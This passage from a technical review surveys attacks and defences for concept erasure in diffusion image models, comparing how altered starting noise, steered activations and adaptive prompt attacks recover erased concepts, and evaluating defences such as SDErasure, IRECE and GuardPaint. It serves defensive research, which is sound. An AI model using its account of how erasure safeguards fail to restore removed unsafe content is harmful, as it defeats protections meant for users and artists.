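*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on diffusion models in attacks and defences and recorded the attacker's knowledge, the query budget and access to the target. Its eight-question quality checklist covers datasets, metrics, baselines, the range of target models and published code, but not negative controls. Each item in the following table can change a result, sometimes by more than the difference between two safeguards.

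| What to state | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Sampler | In tests by Choi and colleagues, a different sampler raised the ASR against a fixed negative direction from 45 to 60% |
| Number of steps | DIA-PT's effect on edits fell from 4.9 points at 20 steps to 1.5 at 1,000 |
| Guidance scale | A large scale amplifies inversion errors, while on null text the scale has no effect |
| Access | On null text, ESD's rate was 93% with noise from the erased model and 57% with noise from the original |
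| Compute | With too few rounds of adjustment, TINA recovered tenches in 46% of cases instead of 70% |
| Number of tries | At a 10% chance per image, 20 tries succeed at least once for 88% of prompts |
| Negative control | TINA "recovered" Van Gogh's style from an untrained network in 60% of cases |
| Attack adapted to the defence | Receler's rate rose from 12% with a transferred embedding to 56% with one learned on Receler itself |

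Evaluations should report an attack's compute in a unit that others can use. *Erased but Exploitable* converts its search rounds into the number of images requested from the target, at ten candidates per round. For white-box attacks, the number of denoiser runs and gradient computations would be a better unit, because a single finished image can require thousands of them.

Testing with an attack adapted to the defence is the hardest requirement to meet, because researchers who propose a defence have little reason to break it. Tests with published prompts or transferred noises show only how well the defence resists attackers who don't know about it. At a minimum, the attacker should optimise through the complete defended system, with a budget at least as large as the one that succeeded on the undefended model.

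### How much depends on Stable Diffusion 1.4

All the M-ErasureBench results, the main results of Shi and colleagues, four of the five erasure methods in EMMA, and the tests in *TEA* and *UnHype* rely on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that uses a U-Net. Sharing a model makes results easier to compare, but many apparently independent findings could reflect the peculiarities of that one network.

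Evidence on transformer-based denoisers is growing but scattered. Xiang and colleagues reconstructed the erased concept of parachutes in PixArt, and Xue and colleagues steered activations in FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, both flow-matching models. Shi and colleagues tested one dog breed on FLUX.1-schnell, but the result was inconclusive. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) covers both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, but its attack updates the model's parameters, so it measures how easily a concept can be retaught rather than how the model responds to an altered state.

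The old tests would have to be adapted for these models. A handover after 10 of 50 steps has no direct counterpart in a model that finishes in four, so the handover point has to be specified by noise level instead of step number. In a guidance-distilled model, the guidance scale is an input to the network instead of a multiplier, so the same value may not produce the same amount of guidance as in an undistilled model.

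Researchers have not settled whether to count attack success on video per frame or per clip. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of frames, independently of each other, it will flag 63 per cent of 100-frame clips at least once. Errors on neighbouring frames are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but researchers still have to specify whether one flagged frame is enough to count a clip as a success. The video experiments in *TrajCFG* concerned guidance quality and included no attack.

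Hosted systems are harder to assess from outside, because users can't modify intermediate states directly and the operator's filters also act on each request. An ASR measured from outside therefore describes the whole service, and it depends on whether refusals are counted as failed attempts or excluded. Only the operator, or an evaluator with the operator's access, can run the tests that M-ErasureBench applies to open models.

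## Which defences act on the states rather than on the prompt?

A prompt filter can't detect a change to the starting noise, because the text stays the same. Some defences therefore train the denoiser to respond differently to particular states, and others inspect or repair states while the sampler runs. Most published tests use prompts, so they show little about how these defences handle an altered state.

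### Erasing a concept at chosen steps

ESD trains on states from the whole trajectory, whereas *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) fine-tunes the denoiser to steer away from the concept only in the late steps. Before fine-tuning, it makes a closed-form edit to the cross-attention layers, much like UCE's. The early steps fix the layout, which a picture of a church shares with pictures of many other buildings, so leaving those steps alone should do less damage to unrelated pictures.

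The printed loss doesn't match this description. It runs over steps from t_0 to T, and in the usual numbering T is the noisiest state, where sampling starts. Either the preprint uses the reverse numbering, or the formula trains the early sampling steps. Carter tested TRACE only with ordinary prompts, not with adversarial prompts or altered states.

*TRCE* (2025) instead steers the trajectory early, using a reference model's safe and unsafe predictions, since the paper reports that a diffusion model first forms outlines and adds specific details after a turning point.

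Training on early steps and training on late steps both leave the model vulnerable if an attacker can write to the state. If training changes the denoiser's behaviour only in the first 10 of 50 steps, the edited model never runs those steps in a completion test with a handover at step 10, so it finishes the church much as the original would. Late training covers the handover, but by then the state contains strong evidence of a church, and a small change to the prediction won't remove it. Gradient ascent, which trains directly on noisy pictures of the concept, resisted the handover best, but it also made the model much worse at generating unrelated concepts.

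In *SDErasure* (ICLR 2026), Miao, Fang and colleagues choose the steps separately for each concept. They found that each concept depends on a narrow set of critical timesteps, which they locate with a diffusion classifier. The classifier adds noise to a picture and compares how accurately the denoiser predicts that noise under different descriptions. The more the concept's name improves the prediction at a timestep's noise level, the more that timestep matters for the concept.

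At the selected steps, a "score rematching" loss aligns the edited model's prediction for the unwanted concept with the prediction for an anchor concept, such as "building" for "church". The method can also erase a concept without an anchor. Two further losses protect the early steps and other concepts. Miao and colleagues report an FID of 6.74, compared with 9.51, presumably for the best earlier method.

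SDErasure has been tested with altered activations at least once, in the audit by Shi and colleagues. They added the erased concept's weakened features to the edited model's activations, and the table shows how often a detector then found the concept.

| Erased concept | Unedited model | SDErasure, concept's own features | SDErasure, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 81% | 6% |
| Truck | 100% | 80% | 5% |
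| Bicycle | 100% | 81% | 44% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 3% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 81% | 14% |
| Kirchner's style | 89% | 15% | 0% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Steering brought back all four objects by the audit's standard, so choosing the steps carefully did not prevent recovery. The SDErasure checkpoint differs from the original only in its cross-attention projections. ESD-x and UCE change the same kind of layer, and both did badly in the completion test. Random features of matching strength also produced bicycle detections in 44 per cent of images, so either the erasure of bicycles is fragile or the detector responds to something other than bicycles.

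These figures come from the exploratory part of the audit. They may be too high, like the rate for cats under UCE, which fell sharply in a fresh test.

### Replacing part of the state with noise

Weng and colleagues introduced IRECE together with M-ErasureBench. It runs on top of an erased model and intervenes once, about a fifth of the way through sampling:

1. It reads the cross-attention maps for the erased concept's name and adds them up across layers.
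2. It marks every position where the total exceeds a threshold.
3. It replaces the state at those positions with fresh Gaussian noise and lets sampling continue.

With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, a state at that point is about 0.21 times the image plus 0.98 times noise. Pure noise of variance 1 therefore has almost exactly the right noise level for that step, and only the trace of the object is missing. Weng and colleagues found that intervening earlier disrupts the whole picture, while intervening later causes blending artefacts and leaves parts of the object. The noise level offers a further reason for the artefacts, since a patch of pure noise is much too noisy for a later step where a normal state contains only 0.6 times noise.

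The results below show how often the detector found the erased class in images generated with null text. The starting noise for each image came from inverting a picture of that class.

| Erased model | Noise from the erased model | With IRECE | Noise from the original model | With IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.3% | 29.0% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.5% | 95.2% | 54.7% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |

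IRECE helps considerably against altered starting noise, but the class still appears in 29 to 55 per cent of images on average. Results also vary widely between classes. With noise from the erased model, IRECE reduced the rate for trucks to between 9 and 27 per cent, but cars still appeared in 63 to 82 per cent of images. Perhaps the denoiser fills a gap in a road with another car because the null text doesn't steer it towards anything else.

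The attacks were not adapted to IRECE. An attacker who can write to the state could change it after IRECE has acted, and IRECE would not act again. Weng and colleagues report no run time, no overall quality score and no results for pictures without the erased class. Their evidence that the rest of the picture stays intact consists of examples. IRECE should add little computation, because it needs attention maps at only one step.

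The main description takes those maps from the original model, which responds normally to the concept's name, although the published algorithm uses the erased model in white-box tests. An operator can keep an unedited copy on a private server, but distributing it with the open weights would give users the concept that the erasure was supposed to remove.

### Moving the clean estimate away from examples

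Training-free safe denoisers, which Mingyu Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, use pictures of the unwanted content instead of its name. The principle follows from the way the clean estimate averages over possible pictures. If q is the probability that the current state comes from an unwanted picture, then

D = (1 − q) · D_safe + q · D_unwanted

where D is the ordinary estimate and the other two are the estimates for wanted and unwanted pictures. Solving for D_safe gives

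D_safe = D + [q / (1 − q)] · (D − D_unwanted)

The correction pushes the estimate away from the unwanted pictures with a strength equal to the odds, just as in dynamic negative guidance. But here D_unwanted can come from stored examples, each weighted by how well it explains the current state:

weight of example y ∝ exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s)

Here x is the rescaled state from the earlier examples and s is its noise variance. The calculation uses no text and starts again from the current state at each step. In theory, unlike a running tally, it responds immediately to a changed state, even with null text.

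The drawback is that a concept includes far more pictures than anyone can store. Suppose a new picture of a car differs from the nearest stored example by 0.5 in each of the latent's 16,384 entries, which gives a squared distance of 4,096. At a noise variance of 100, still close to the start of sampling, this difference alone makes the example's weight about 800 million times smaller than for an exact match. The formula as written would detect near-copies of the examples but not new cars, so a practical version needs a looser measure of similarity.

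Comparing the state with stored examples requires no extra run of the denoiser. The added computation depends mainly on the number of examples. The effect on image quality depends on how strongly the correction acts on harmless images that resemble the examples.

### Repairing the picture before it is finished

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) decodes intermediate states into pictures and uses a small image network, the auditor, to check them for nudity or violence. If the auditor finds nothing, sampling continues unchanged. Otherwise, an inpainting model proposes five repairs for the marked region. The auditor scores each one, and the sampler accepts the best repair only if it is safer than the original and meets minimum scores for visual quality and agreement with the prompt. *GuardPaint* then converts the repaired picture back into a state at the right noise level.

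In the recommended setting, the auditor checks only the last two steps. Dhoot and colleagues note that decoded states show mostly noise until 70 to 80 per cent of the way through sampling. Checking this late should also help against changed states, since the auditor looks at what appears in the picture, whatever caused it. But they tested only prompt attacks by people who can query the model but not see inside it.

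| Model | Attack | ASR without GuardPaint | ASR with GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |

The improvement on the newer models is small and may not be real. Dhoot and colleagues took the undefended rates from an existing benchmark instead of measuring them again. Those rates are all multiples of 0.25 per cent, as they would be for 400 images, but the defended rates are not. The two sets of rates therefore probably come from different numbers of images, and a difference of 1.3 points could easily be due to that or to chance.

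When no repair passes all the tests, GuardPaint keeps the original trajectory. This protects harmless images from bad repairs, but it can also let an unsafe image through. That is more likely when the prompt asks for the unwanted content, because a repair must also match the prompt. An operator would still need to check the finished image and refuse it if necessary.

A repair takes 7 to 8 seconds per checked step on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, mostly for five inpainting passes of about 1.4 seconds each. On FLUX.1-dev it takes about 20 seconds, so repairs at both checked steps would add about 40 seconds to one picture. If the auditor finds nothing, the check is the only extra computation at each step. Two automated measures of agreement with the prompt stayed within 0.05 of their values without the defence, though repairs made too early on flow-matching models sometimes left blurred patches.

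The auditor missed 22 per cent of the nudity images in its test set. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the auditor could craft images to fool it. The auditor has no category for a painter's style or a particular object, so using GuardPaint to suppress those would require new training data.

### Who controls the sampler?

Defences that run during generation all assume that the operator controls the sampling code. This is true of a hosted service, but simpler measures may be more effective there. The server can draw the starting noise itself and refuse latents, learned embeddings and activations from users. A service that accepts noise from users can be attacked even if its weights are secret, because noise computed on the original model worked just as well against UCE.

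Image editing is the main exception, because an uploaded picture becomes part of a state. The operator can check uploads with the same detector it uses on outputs. It can also start edits from noisier states, which reduces the upload's influence but makes the result look less like the user's picture.

A check on the finished image works whether the prompt or an intermediate state caused the problem. The check makes mistakes, and users can try again, so limiting repeated attempts is useful even with a good checker.

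People who run open weights can delete IRECE, a safe denoiser, GuardPaint, Safe Latent Diffusion or Conditioned Activation Transport from the code. Changes to the weights, such as SDErasure or STEREO, are harder to undo, but AdvUnlearn's edited text encoder protects a model only until someone puts the original encoder back. Weng and colleagues cite work by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a few sample pictures brought erased concepts back.

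### Filtering the training data

Developers can also filter pictures of a concept out of the training data, so that the model has less to learn it from. This leaves no safeguard to delete, and it doesn't depend on which prompt or state a user supplies. But a filter can miss pictures. If it catches 99 per cent of 100,000 pictures of a concept, 1,000 remain in the dataset. The filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 let some explicit content through.

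Training that model took 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 24 days on 256 GPUs, whereas UCE edits a model in less than a minute. The comparison is fair when an artist objects after a model is finished and the developer would have to retrain it. If the developer hasn't trained the model yet, most of those hours are needed anyway, and filtering adds only its own work and any loss of quality. Weng and colleagues say that retraining on filtered data often reduces image quality.

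The studies of erased models did not include a model trained without the concept, so their results don't show how well filtering the training data protects against altered states.

The next table compares these defences. Only IRECE has results on altered starting noise from both before and after the defence was applied.

| Defence | Access it assumes | Point of intervention | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
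| TRACE | Users may have the weights | Training, for late steps | Ordinary prompts only | Fine-tuning for each concept |
| SDErasure | Users may have the weights | Training, at steps chosen for each concept | Steered activations brought back four of four objects and one of three styles | Fine-tuning for each concept |
| IRECE | Operator controls sampling | One step, about a fifth of the way through | Altered starting noise on null text: 93–95% reduced to 35–54% with noise from the erased model | Attention maps at one step; effect on quality not measured |
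| Safe denoisers | Operator controls sampling | The clean estimate during sampling | In theory, correct at any state if the odds and estimates are exact | Comparison with stored examples |
| GuardPaint | Operator controls sampling | The last two steps | Prompt attacks only | 7–8 seconds per repaired step, or 20 on FLUX.1-dev |
| Input limits and image check | Hosted service | Before and after sampling | Users can't alter states directly; the rest depends on the detector | A detector run per image, and fewer features for users |
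| Filtered training data | Users may have the weights | Before training | Explicit content remained in Stable Diffusion 2.0; no tests with altered states | 150,000 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
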